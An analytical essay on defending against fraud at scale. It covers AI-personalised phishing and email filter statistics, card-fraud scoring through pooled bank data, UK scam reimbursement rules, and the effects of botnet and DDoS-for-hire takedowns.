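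Direct tests of filters are less reassuring. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) had language models reword 600 phishing emails and tested filters on both versions. Gmail's filter missed 11 of the originals, 41 of the emails reworded without examples to follow, and 117 of those reworded with examples. Misses by the open-source filter SpamAssassin rose from 24 to 135. However, Gmail's filter also flagged 27 of 600 legitimate emails, a rate users would hardly tolerate in their daily mail. The test probably left out much of the evidence about senders that Gmail normally uses, so it is a poor guide to how the whole system performs.

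A more serious objection to relying on pooled traffic is that AI can vary other parts of an attack besides the text. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that malicious files that do the same thing now often have unique fingerprints, and that security teams see thousands of indicators that attackers never reuse. Earlier sightings are less useful against such files. The article also reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks, which ask for a reply or a routine business action instead of a click.

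Defenders can use language models too, and large providers have more data to give them. Google trained one on phishing, malware and spam. Wen wrote that it blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user reports each day. Gmail users had been sending these reports for years, but Google could examine only a tiny fraction of them.

Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes a way to depend less on such reports. Cloudflare uses language models to sort millions of unwanted emails by type, and found that many posed as ordinary sales offers. It trained a separate model on these emails and combined the model's score with the sender's reputation and the behaviour of the links. Reports of sales-style phishing that Cloudflare had missed fell from 965 a day in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 in the fourth. The decline may partly reflect fewer such attacks, or fewer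 users noticing them.

### What "99.9% blocked" leaves out

In 2026 Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* still says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. It also says that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 14 million would get through every day, roughly one for every 170 of Gmail's 2.5 billion users. The percentage depends mostly on bulk mail, which is the easiest kind to catch.

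*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* cites a Barracuda finding that personalised attacks (spear phishing) make up 0.1% of phishing emails but are linked to 66% of data breaches. A filter that caught every bulk phishing email and missed every personalised one would therefore block 99.9% of phishing emails.

The figure also does not measure how much legitimate mail the filter blocks. Microsoft publishes both error rates. According to Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025), in July 2025 Microsoft put its miss rate for malicious emails at 0.003% and its rate of wrongly blocking clean ones at 0.001%. The meaning of such small percentages depends heavily on what they are a share of. If one email in 1,000 is malicious, a filter that misses 3% of malicious emails misses 0.003% of all email.

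A provider also cannot count attacks that nobody has recognised. Microsoft (2026) reported that its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats than the next-best email gateway. Its competitor Proofpoint reported that a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked for customers had got past Microsoft. Both can be true, because each company mainly counts the threats that its own system detects. Microsoft also credits Defender with 96% of the malicious mail that it and add-on products caught after delivery, but this figure excludes any email that none of them recognised.

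An outside test gives a better idea of performance on bulk mail. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) ran live email through the basic filter in Microsoft 365 for 17 days in May 2026. The filter let through 108 of 25,610 spam messages and none of 3,704 phishing emails. It also blocked five of 376 legitimate emails, a rate more than a thousand times the one Microsoft publishes, though from a very small sample. Virus Bulletin was testing add-on products and cautions against drawing general conclusions about Microsoft's filter. 84% of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which plants email addresses on websites to attract spammers, so that share would not include messages written from research on the recipient.

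### Messages aimed at one person

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024) explains that attackers used to have to choose between bulk phishing, which was cheap but rarely worked, and spear phishing, which worked well but took time. AI has largely removed the need to choose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers, randomly divided into four groups. In one group, an AI system researched each recipient and wrote them a personalized email, and 54% clicked on the link. Emails written by human experts also got 54%, while ordinary spam got 12%. Groups of about 25 people are large enough to show a large advantage over spam, but too small to show that the AI matched the experts exactly.

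These emails had to pass real filters, but the researchers helped them through. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that they sent the emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters. They had more trouble with the ordinary spam, which many email programs blocked in preliminary tests, often because other people had already reported the same text or links. The researchers toned it down until every program they tried accepted it. The click rates do not distinguish between emails that a filter stopped and emails that a person ignored.

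*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports a much larger experiment at a German university, but its emails bypassed the filter because the university had put the sending server on its list of trusted senders. Of the staff who received a personalised email written by AI, 10.0% clicked, compared with 24.2% of those whose email a researcher had personalised by hand. A real attacker might do better, because the researchers used fairly small open-weight models on their own computer and all the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming.

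The researchers separately tested the university's commercial filter against their attacks, and it flagged one of 3,949 emails. This is the most worrying result about filters, but the links in the experiment led to a training page, so there was no malicious website for a filter to find. The researchers also reused sender names, which they noted could have given the campaign away once somebody spotted the pattern. They did not test how quickly a provider that saw similar emails at hundreds of organisations would have spotted it.

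Criminals do not seem to have widely adopted this degree of personalisation. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails based on people's social media posts with 3,937 real spear phishing emails from an industry collection. AI judges gave the real emails 8.6% for personalisation and the AI-written ones between 75% and 92%. The collection includes older emails, and people may be less likely to report the most convincing ones, so the gap between current attacks and the AI-written emails is probably smaller.

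Language models can also help to recognise such emails. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, judge 381 emails, and it detected 97.25% of the phishing with no false positives. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, and a model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 18 right. A model with that error rate would be useless on its own in a real mailbox, where a much larger share of the mail is legitimate. A language model can judge a message without access to anyone else's mail, so a small company can run one too. A large provider can also check the messages it flags against the sender's record with other users.

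To estimate profit, the researchers assumed that a successful attack brings in $136. They had no reliable figure for the share of criminal clicks that lead to money, so they borrowed 2.35% from ordinary online marketing. With a click rate of 54%, each email then earns about $1.72 on average and costs about five cents, excluding labour, so a filter would have to stop 97% of the emails to make the attack unprofitable. With the 10% click rate from the German university, each email earns only 32 cents, and stopping 84% would be enough.

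One of the five cents per email pays for sender reputation. The researchers assumed that a new domain costs about $1 and can send about 100 emails before spam filters flag it. If providers flagged it after ten, the domain would cost ten cents per email, more than twice as much as the AI. The attacker also has to recover the cost of building the system, which the researchers put at about $16,000. On their middle assumptions, this takes around 10,000 recipients, and therefore about 100 domains. Coding agents have probably lowered this break-even point since, but an attacker seeking profit still has to email a lot of people, and a large provider will see many of those emails.

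An espionage group has no such minimum, because it may want to get into only one professor's mailbox.

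## Payment cards: scoring every transaction against the network's history

Unlike a spy, a criminal who wants money still has to get paid after the email reaches its target. If the payment goes by card, several companies see it before it completes, and one of them can refuse it. The victim also notices the loss and has a financial reason to report it, an advantage that email providers mostly lack.

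### One payment, from shop to bank

Suppose someone types a card number into a website to buy a $90 pair of shoes. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes what happens next. The shop sends the card number and the price to its acquirer, the bank that handles its card income. The acquirer forwards the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer approves or declines the request and sends its answer back the same way. The money moves later, typically within a day.

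The shop knows what the customer bought and from which device, but only for its own sales. The acquirer sees payments to all the shops it serves. The issuer sees every payment its customer makes with the card, and the network sees payments between all the shops and issuers that use it. The issuer and the network see the amount, the country, the acquirer and a code for the type of shop, but normally not the items bought.

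The issuer bases its decision partly on a fraud score, an estimate of how likely it is that someone other than the cardholder is paying. Software computes the score before the issuer answers the request. The best-known such software is Falcon, which the American company HNC introduced in September 1992. According to HNC (1993), it runs at the issuer and compares each request with the cardholder's usual purchases and the latest fraud trends. FICO, the credit-scoring company that bought HNC in 2002, says in a statement carried by FF News that Falcon responds in under a second. Falcon keeps a profile of each cardholder and merchant and updates it with every transaction, so it does not need to search through years of purchases while the customer waits.

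A network can compute a score too. *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998) describes a service the two companies planned for Mastercard's member banks, which would combine data on the cardholder, the merchant and the location.

$90 may be an ordinary amount for this customer. The score rises if it is her third purchase in ten minutes, or if the shop is in a country where she has never bought anything. It should rise further if other people's cards were used fraudulently at the same shop that morning, but other banks probably issued those cards.

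### Why rival banks pooled their data

Before scoring software, banks used simple rules. Mellon Bank's system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, including those of many people on holiday. In American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, the bank's fraud manager said staff examined up to 1,000 flagged transactions a day and made about 150 daily calls to cardholders, but found only one fraud a week. Mellon then installed a neural network, software that learns from past examples, and found four frauds a day with about 120 calls. Calls per fraud fell from roughly 1,000 to 30.

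Mellon had already been monitoring the same 1.6 million accounts, so the gain came from better analysis rather than from seeing more accounts. The software came from Nestor, a competitor of HNC. HNC's Falcon also drew on a wider set of data. It rated each account with two models, one based on the individual cardholder's habits and the other on fraud data from all of HNC's clients.

Pooling helps because fraud is rare and a model needs many examples of it. Siegel (2024) calculates that if one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, it takes 10 million transactions to collect 10,000 frauds. A small bank with 100,000 transactions would have about 100 frauds to learn from, and perhaps none of the newest kind. Siegel reports that a small group of banks agreed in 1992 to combine their records, even though they competed for customers. A bank must contribute its own data to use Falcon, which prevents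 free-riding and gives even the smallest member a model trained on every member's data.

The pool has grown from about 25 million accounts at nine clients in 1993 to more than 4 billion cards at over 10,000 institutions, according to FICO. FICO's *Falcon Intelligence Network* also argues that models trained on thousands of institutions' data are more accurate than models trained on one bank's. This is plausible, but FICO sells the pooled model. Siegel credits Falcon with cutting American card fraud losses by more than 70%. That figure is hard to check, because banks introduced chips and other protections over the same period, and nobody can observe what the losses would have been without Falcon.

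### Finding the shop that leaked the cards

Pooled records can also show where thieves stole card numbers. If malware on a restaurant's payment terminal copies customers' cards, the fraudulent purchases may happen weeks later at electronics shops on the other side of the world. Those purchases don't point to the restaurant, but earlier records show that the copied cards had all been used there. Banks call the search for such a shared merchant common-point-of-purchase analysis.

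Suppose an issuer has a million cards and customers report fraud on 200 of them in one month. The issuer counts how many of those 200 cards were used at each place in the preceding weeks and compares the counts with what chance would produce.

| Where customers had used their cards (illustrative) | All cards | Defrauded cards expected by chance | Defrauded cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | 400,000 | 80 | 82 |
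| Petrol station | 50,000 | 10 | 11 |
| Restaurant | 2,000 | 0.4 | 60 |

The supermarket has the most defrauded customers only because so many people shop there, whereas the restaurant has 150 times as many as expected. Of the restaurant's 2,000 customers, 3% have already suffered fraud, compared with 0.014% of everyone else. The issuer can replace the other 1,940 cards before anyone misuses them. If a replacement card costs $10 and an average fraud costs $200, replacing them all saves money if more than 5% would otherwise be misused.

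A bank with 10,000 cards and the same mix of customers would have two defrauded cards that month. One of them might have been used at the restaurant, but that would prove nothing. The network, or a pool such as Falcon's, can combine many small banks' cases and find the restaurant for them.

The method works less well when the breached shop is very popular. If thieves had taken 60 of the 200 cards from the supermarket instead, the issuer would find about 116 supermarket customers among its defrauded cards, rather than the 80 it expected. It could notice the difference, but would then have to consider replacing 400,000 cards, at a cost of $4 million. Krebs on Security (2015) describes the same difficulty for banks. After a breach, networks send each bank a list of compromised cards but rarely name the merchant. A bank can often identify the merchant from the list, unless most of its customers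 shop there anyway.

Holmes, of the software company SAS, points out in *How to uncover common point of purchase* that the analysis also can't begin until somebody has lost money. It uses the early victims' losses to protect other cardholders. Criminals can't evade it by using AI to write better, because the evidence consists of places and dates.

### Good feedback, and a reason to act on it

When cardholders see a charge they don't recognize, they usually complain, and the bank learns that its software missed a fraud. The bank also learns when it has wrongly declined a card, because the customer often calls to get the payment approved. According to Siegel, FICO gets nearly a million labelled frauds this way without having to pay people to examine transactions.

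The fraud labels can be missing, late or wrong. FICO counts a charge as fraud only if the cardholder formally certifies that it was, and cardholders are less likely to do this for small amounts, so the model learns less about small frauds. Cardholders can also dispute a charge many months later, and some falsely dispute purchases they made themselves.

Complaints matter partly because banks usually have to refund the customer. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association UK Finance, says banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud. Network rules then determine which company bears the loss. In a chargeback, the issuer reclaims the money from the acquirer, which reclaims it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer pays. Acquirers therefore charge risky merchants more and commonly hold back 10% of those merchants' revenue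 for three to six months.

This arrangement gives the banks that can see fraud a stronger reason to stop it than an email provider has to stop phishing. But an online shop often bears a fraud loss even though it sees only its own customers, while the network, which has the widest view, mostly passes the loss between its members.

### Fraud as a share of spending

British figures show what card defences have achieved over a decade. The ones below come from UK Finance, which collects them from its members.

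| United Kingdom | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 7.6p | 5.7p |
| Card fraud losses | £618m | £574m | £595m |
| of which counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £8.7m | £4.7m |
| of which remote purchases (online, phone or post) | £432m | £453m | £424m |
| Cases of card fraud | 1.8m | 2.8m | 3.8m |
| Scams in which the victim authorised the payment | no comparable figure | £421m | £576m |

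Losses fell by about a third as a share of spending, while the number of cases doubled. Criminals took an average of £158 from each card in 2025, down from £410 in 2015. Early detection would have this effect, since a bank that blocks a card after the second fraudulent purchase prevents the third. UK Finance credits extra checks on online payments with reducing the average loss. It also estimates that its members stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. That figure may be inflated, because a criminal who tries the same card five times and succeeds once may add four prevented frauds to the total.

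In the European Economic Area, card fraud rose from 0.026% of spending in the first half of 2022 to 0.031% a year later, according to NoCash's *Payment fraud reported by the industry across the EEA amounted to €4.3bn* (2024). The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* gives a rate of only 0.001% for credit transfers, which include very large payments between businesses. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) reported that the rate across all payment types was stable at about 0.002% in 2024, but losses rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion in a year. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report on payment fraud* puts card losses at €1.3 billion, well below losses on transfers.

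### From forged cards to persuaded customers

Thieves can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but the chip that replaced it is much harder to copy. British banks moved to chips in the mid-2000s, and by 2025 counterfeit cards caused less than 1% of card fraud losses. Remote purchases, where a thief needs only the card's details, caused 71%.

Banks then added checks to online payments. European law requires strong customer authentication for many of them, which means customers must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. The EBA found that this still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop. According to UK Finance, criminals have adapted by tricking people into reading out one-time passcodes, which they use to make a purchase or to register the card in a digital wallet on their own phone. FICO warns in *UK Demonstrates Resilience in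 the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* that once the wallet is set up, the fraudster can spend large amounts unchecked. The consumer group Which? says the checks only "briefly deterred" card fraudsters, and cases of remote-purchase fraud rose 13% in 2025 to a record 3.2 million.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal persuades the customer to send a bank transfer for what seems to be a purchase, an investment or help for someone they love. These scams cost British victims about £2,300 per case in 2025, nearly 15 times as much as the average card fraud. Because the real customer makes the transfer, on their usual phone and with the right password, the bank lacks most of the evidence that exposes a card thief.

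A similar shift has taken place within APP fraud. British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies new account details. Scams in which the victim means to pay someone legitimate fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim means to pay a business or lover that turns out to be the criminal's invention or front grew by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. A name check doesn't stop these scams, because the name is correct. Investment scams often start with small payments, so the later, larger ones look less unusual.

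These totals don't prove that the same criminals moved from one fraud to the next, because online shopping grew enormously over the period and would have attracted more fraud anyway. Still, although each defence reduced the kind of fraud it was built for, total losses were higher in 2025, at £1.28 billion, than in 2020.

### Making both banks pay

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the receiving bank is often best placed to spot the fraud. The victim's bank sees one customer pay a stranger, while the receiving bank can see a new account take money from several unconnected people and pass it on within minutes. Criminals use these "mule accounts" to collect and move stolen money. Until recently the receiving bank had little reason to look for them, because a voluntary code put most of the cost of refunds on victims' banks, and only on those that had signed it.

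Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The rule covers domestic transfers by consumers, small charities and very small businesses, but not payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. A firm can deduct up to £100 from each claim and can refuse to reimburse customers who were seriously careless, unless they are vulnerable.

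The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate its first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments, Britain's main instant-transfer system, was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) gives a higher repayment rate of 88%, with £316 million repaid by the end of March 2026, because it counts only claims that qualify under the rule.

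The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group, and its best evidence comes from comparing firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Of the five that had received the least, none cut its rate by more than 23%, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved anyway, but several told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had made them invest. One said its chief executive had led a review of its defences, which resulted in new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money.

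UK Finance's figures show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. Because of this delay, Frontier Economics could not yet assess the rule's effect on investment scams, which are the most costly kind.

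Some of the fraud has probably moved elsewhere. Losses on international APP payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of that rise, the increase would cancel more than half of the £73 million gain. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule. Firms also spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and handling claims, so the measured net benefit is only £17 million to £29 million a year. The benefit would be larger if scams would have kept growing without the rule, which Frontier Economics thinks is likely.

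The rule gave both banks a reason to act but did not combine what each could see. British firms still struggle to share data in real time. Sharing is worth little until most firms take part, smaller firms doubt it would be worth the cost, and an effort to make it compulsory has stalled. Card issuers avoided much of this problem because they were already connected through a network and HNC would not sell them its software unless they shared their data.

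### Cutting off the spammers' banks

The Storm botnet's spam campaigns also depended on card payments, because the pharmacies they advertised had to charge customers. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues looked for the point in this business where spammers had the fewest alternatives. They followed the links in huge collections of spam, identified the sales organisation behind each shop, and bought goods to see which banks took the money.

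Spammers could replace most of what they used. A new web address cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies could host a website. But the 76 purchases for which the researchers obtained payment details went through only 13 acquiring banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and opening a new account took days or weeks. The researchers suggested that American issuers refuse certain payments to those banks. A few undercover purchases would keep the list of banks current, and updating it would take less time than a spammer needs to find another bank.

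Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and that closing three banks would not end spam. McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, were able to test the idea soon afterwards, when owners of counterfeited brands began making undercover purchases and complaining to the card networks. The network identified the acquirer and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. In nearly all cases, the merchant account was no longer in use within 30 days of a complaint.

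The researchers had been buying from 40 sales organisations for two years, so they could see what happened after an account disappeared. The seller's next successful sale went through the same bank 36% of the time when there had been no complaint, but only 11% of the time after one. After a complaint, 69% of sellers resurfaced at a different bank. Changing banks was expensive because the old bank could keep the money it had withheld, sometimes more than $1 million.

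Complaints did less to stop sales altogether. The researchers could make no further purchase in 21% of cases after a complaint and 18% without one. For counterfeit software the figures were 38% and 18%, but for pharmacies they were 13% and 18%. One software maker had pursued every seller and every new account they opened, so no bank could expect to profit from taking them on. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were richer. The numbers are small, with only 16 complaints about software accounts, and a Latvian bank that many of the software sellers used collapsed at about the same time. Still, one spammer complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm", and members of Russian-language forums reported that the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

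Surviving pharmacies tried to keep investigators out by phoning new customers or demanding photo identification, which also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Google (2015) later counted the disruption of payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among the successes of academic research on abuse.

The card networks had processed these payments for years. They knew that a merchant in Azerbaijan was selling medicines, but nothing in the payment showed that spam had brought in the customers. The undercover purchases linked each website to a merchant account. The networks could then act because the sellers depended on card payments. In an earlier study of one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue had come through card networks. A seller whose customers will pay in cryptocurrency would be harder to stop.

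### What AI changes

AI helps most with the frauds that card scoring handles worst. A language model can keep up a romance with hundreds of people at once, and a cloned voice can make a call from a supposed daughter in trouble more convincing. Scammers already coach victims on what to tell the bank if it asks questions, and AI makes that coaching easier. None of this shows up in the payment data. The bank can still notice an unusual amount, a new recipient or a receiving account with a bad record, just as it could when a person wrote the script, but it then has to convince the customer that the payment is a scam. Firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to victims directly to break the scammer's "spell".

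Synthetic identities weaken the feedback that a bank's fraud model learns from. A criminal combines real and invented personal details to open an account in the name of someone who does not exist, and may use it normally for months before borrowing as much as possible and disappearing. Because there is no real cardholder to dispute the charges, the bank may record the loss as an unpaid debt, and its fraud model then learns that the account was legitimate. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two advisers at a partner company warn that criminals use AI-generated faces to pass identity checks when opening accounts. FICO points out that British losses from card identity theft fell by 12% in 2025, to £54 million. This is encouraging for cases in which a real person finds a stranger's account in their name, but it is weak evidence about fraud that uses invented people.

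Shopping agents, AI programs that buy things on a customer's behalf, make some existing fraud signals less useful. An agent may connect from a data centre, fill in a form instantly and visit fifty shops to compare prices, and a program testing stolen cards might behave the same way. Banks and shops that block this behaviour turn away legitimate customers, but allowing it helps thieves. An agent could instead carry a cryptographic credential showing who authorised it and how much it may spend. The bank would then know which agent was paying, but not whether a scammer had persuaded the customer to give the instruction.

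Some payment companies now train general models on the raw sequence of transactions, much as developers train language models on text, instead of relying only on features that analysts have chosen. Such a model can learn which transactions normally follow which without anyone labelling the fraud, so it may detect new schemes before customers dispute the charges. Only a company with a very large number of transactions can train one well, which favours the networks and the biggest processors. In an authorised scam, though, the most revealing evidence is what the criminal said to the victim, which the bank doesn't see because it passed through a phone company, a messaging app or an AI model.

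## Botnets: from observing a criminal network to shutting it down

A card network can refuse a payment on its own authority, but no company can shut down a large botnet alone. The hijacked devices sit in homes and offices on thousands of networks. The botnet's operators control them through servers rented from other companies, and often live where foreign police cannot arrest them. Each company sees only part of the botnet, so several have to combine what they know, and they often need a court order before they can act.

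### How a botnet gets its orders

The simplest design uses a central server. XCPE, which Google and its partners broke up in late October 2026, consisted of more than 1.3 million television boxes with malicious software built in by the manufacturer. According to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), the software fetched its settings over the web, then kept a connection open for commands, which could install apps, capture the screen or simulate typing. If an owner deleted the software, the box reinstalled it at the next restart.

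Infected devices usually find their server by looking up a domain name. The registry that manages the name's ending, such as .com, can suspend the name worldwide, so a criminal who relies on one name may lose contact with the whole botnet at once. In many botnets, the malware therefore calculates a list of domain names from the current date, and the criminal, who has the same formula, registers one of them shortly before it is needed.

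A later version of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, generated 50,000 domain names a day, and each infected computer tried 500 of them. If the criminal registered one name, a given computer had a 1% chance of finding it that day. In a botnet of five million, that one name would still reach about 50,000 computers. Defenders had to block all 50,000 names every day, across more than a hundred domain endings. They could attempt this only because anyone who extracted the formula from the malware could calculate the names in advance.

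In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer keeps a list of others and passes orders along, so defenders may have no central server to seize. But defenders can join the network as fake peers and fill the infected computers' lists with addresses they control.

| Operator | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internet or backbone provider | Which devices on its network contact a suspicious server, and when | Block the server, warn customers |
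| Hosting company | The server it rents out, and the addresses that connect to it | Disconnect the server, give police a copy |
| Domain registry | When somebody registered a name, and under what (often false) identity | Suspend the name or point it elsewhere |
| Software maker | Malware on devices that run its software | Remove the malware or stop it from starting |

Lumen, a backbone company that carries traffic between other networks, searches that traffic for clusters of unusual connections. If several Asus routers in different places start contacting the same server, Lumen investigates, often as soon as the server comes online. But Lumen can't remove malware from a router, and it misses traffic that doesn't cross its network. CyberScoop reports that Lumen had counted nearly 60 million addresses of botnet victims, and that the true number of infected devices is much higher.

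### Sinkholing: a count and a means of control

Sinkholing a botnet means redirecting its infected devices so that they contact the defenders' server for orders instead of the criminal's. Defenders can get a registry to change where a domain points, or work out which domain names the malware will generate tomorrow and register them first.

Each connection reveals an address and a time, so the defenders get a worldwide list of infected connections, which no single internet provider had. Providers can use it to warn their customers. Counting the infected devices is harder, because a device whose address changes can appear several times in a monthly count, while devices that share an address appear as one. NetNut, for example, rented out hijacked home devices until the FBI and its partners acted against it in July 2026. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* reports about 1.2 million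 addresses in a typical hour but 33 million over the last 30 days, while Google (2026) estimated that the network had at least two million devices.

A sinkhole also cuts the criminal off from the devices. The malware determines whether defenders can send the devices commands themselves. Conficker accepted new software only if it carried its makers' cryptographic signature, so defenders could use sinkholes to keep infected computers idle but not to clean them. In 2021 police took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee, and sent the infected computers an update that deleted Emotet that April. A private company would rarely have the legal authority to change software on strangers' computers.

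Sinkholes also need upkeep, because an idle device is still infected. When the botnet Srizbi lost its servers in November 2008, the infected computers started looking for new ones at domain names generated by their malware. The security company FireEye registered those names first for about two weeks, then stopped because of the cost. Srizbi's owners registered the next names and regained control of the computers.

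### How long five takedowns lasted

| Takedown | What defenders took | Measured effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | A hosting company's internet connection | Worldwide spam fell by well over half | Spam was back at its old level by about March 2009 |
| Conficker, from 2009 | Generated domain names | The controllers lost contact with most infected computers | Millions of computers were still infected years later |
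| Gameover Zeus, June 2014 | Peer lists and generated names | Nearly all infected computers left the criminals' control, and 31% fewer were infected after six weeks | A new, much smaller version appeared in July 2014 |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Servers, then the malware on victims' computers | Almost no activity for ten months | About 130,000 infected computers by March 2022, against 1.6 million in the ten months before the takedown |
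| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains and the contents of the main server | A slight dip in attacks on one security company's customers | Back to usual by July 2025 |

The McColo shutdown was the quickest to arrange. The companies that connected this Californian host to the rest of the internet cut it off after Brian Krebs, then a reporter at The Washington Post, showed them what it was hosting. They needed no court order. But the shutdown left the hijacked computers untouched, so the botnets' owners only had to find new servers and reconnect.

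In the action against Conficker, Microsoft, security researchers and registries in many countries kept the criminals away from the infected computers for years, but most owners never learned that their computers were infected. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found millions of computers still infected years later, despite extensive clean-up campaigns.

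Gameover Zeus, which stole bank passwords, was harder to attack because it combined peer-to-peer control with generated domain names as a backup. The FBI and its partners had to poison the peer lists and, at the same time, use court orders to block the domain names. The 31% in the table comes from the US Justice Department, which counted connections to its sinkhole.

Of the botnets that returned, Emotet was offline the longest. Its operators had lost their servers and their infected computers, and they started again with help from another gang, which used its TrickBot botnet to install Emotet on computers it already controlled. The two counts in the table come from different organisations and cover different periods, but those differences alone can't explain a twelvefold gap.

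Lumma Stealer recovered fastest. Criminals rent this program to steal passwords and files, and it usually finishes within minutes, so its operators had few long-term infections to lose. Microsoft (2025) had found that it spread through hijacked websites and other malware, and seizing its control domains blocked neither route. According to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*, Lumma's developer wrote that the authorities had wiped the server's disks twice, including the backups, but could not confiscate the machine because of its location. Trend Micro saw attacks on its own customers return to their usual level in June and July. Attacks might have stayed lower elsewhere, but *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender also found Lumma resurgent in early 2026.

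Taking away a botnet's infected devices seems to have hurt it more than taking away its servers or domain names. Five famous cases can't establish this, though, because the botnets also differed in how they made money and how determined their owners were.

### Two waves against DDoS-for-hire services

A better-measured case is the sale of DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Some use botnets, while many send forged requests to misconfigured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. In December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the domains of the 48 largest booters it could reach, about half of those operating. In May 2023 a second wave hit 11 booters, including nine from the first.

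Vu and colleagues measured both waves. Some of them had helped the police identify and rank targets, and they hosted the notice that replaced the seized websites. This gave them unusually good data. If their involvement biased them, it would probably have led them to a more favourable verdict than the one they reached.

Nobody can count every DDoS attack, so the researchers compared four partial counts covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from honeypots, decoys that imitate misconfigured servers and record an attack's target but not who ordered it. The third came from NETSCOUT, which sells DDoS protection and supplied alerts from its customers' networks. These alerts leave out many small attacks. The fourth came from booters, most of which publish running totals to attract customers. The researchers visited 207 booters every Monday to record these totals.

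For each source, a regression model predicted the weekly number of attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year. The researchers then tested whether there were fewer attacks than predicted after each wave.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Drop after allowing for trend and season* | Second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | No significant effect |
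| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | No significant effect |
| NETSCOUT, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | No significant effect |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | No significant effect |

*Calculated from the models' coefficients.

After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours. The revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Two booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new small ones opened.

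Six weeks may overstate how long the first wave reduced attacks, because it came just before Christmas, when attacks often dip. Two of the four sources had shown a significant fall at Christmas 2021 without any takedown. Even if attacks fell by 40% for six full weeks, the first wave prevented less than 5% of a year's attacks. For the second wave, AmpPot's estimate was a 33% drop, but the uncertainty ranged from a 58% drop to a 9% rise. A modest effect could have gone undetected, although none of the other sources pointed to a drop of more than 1%.

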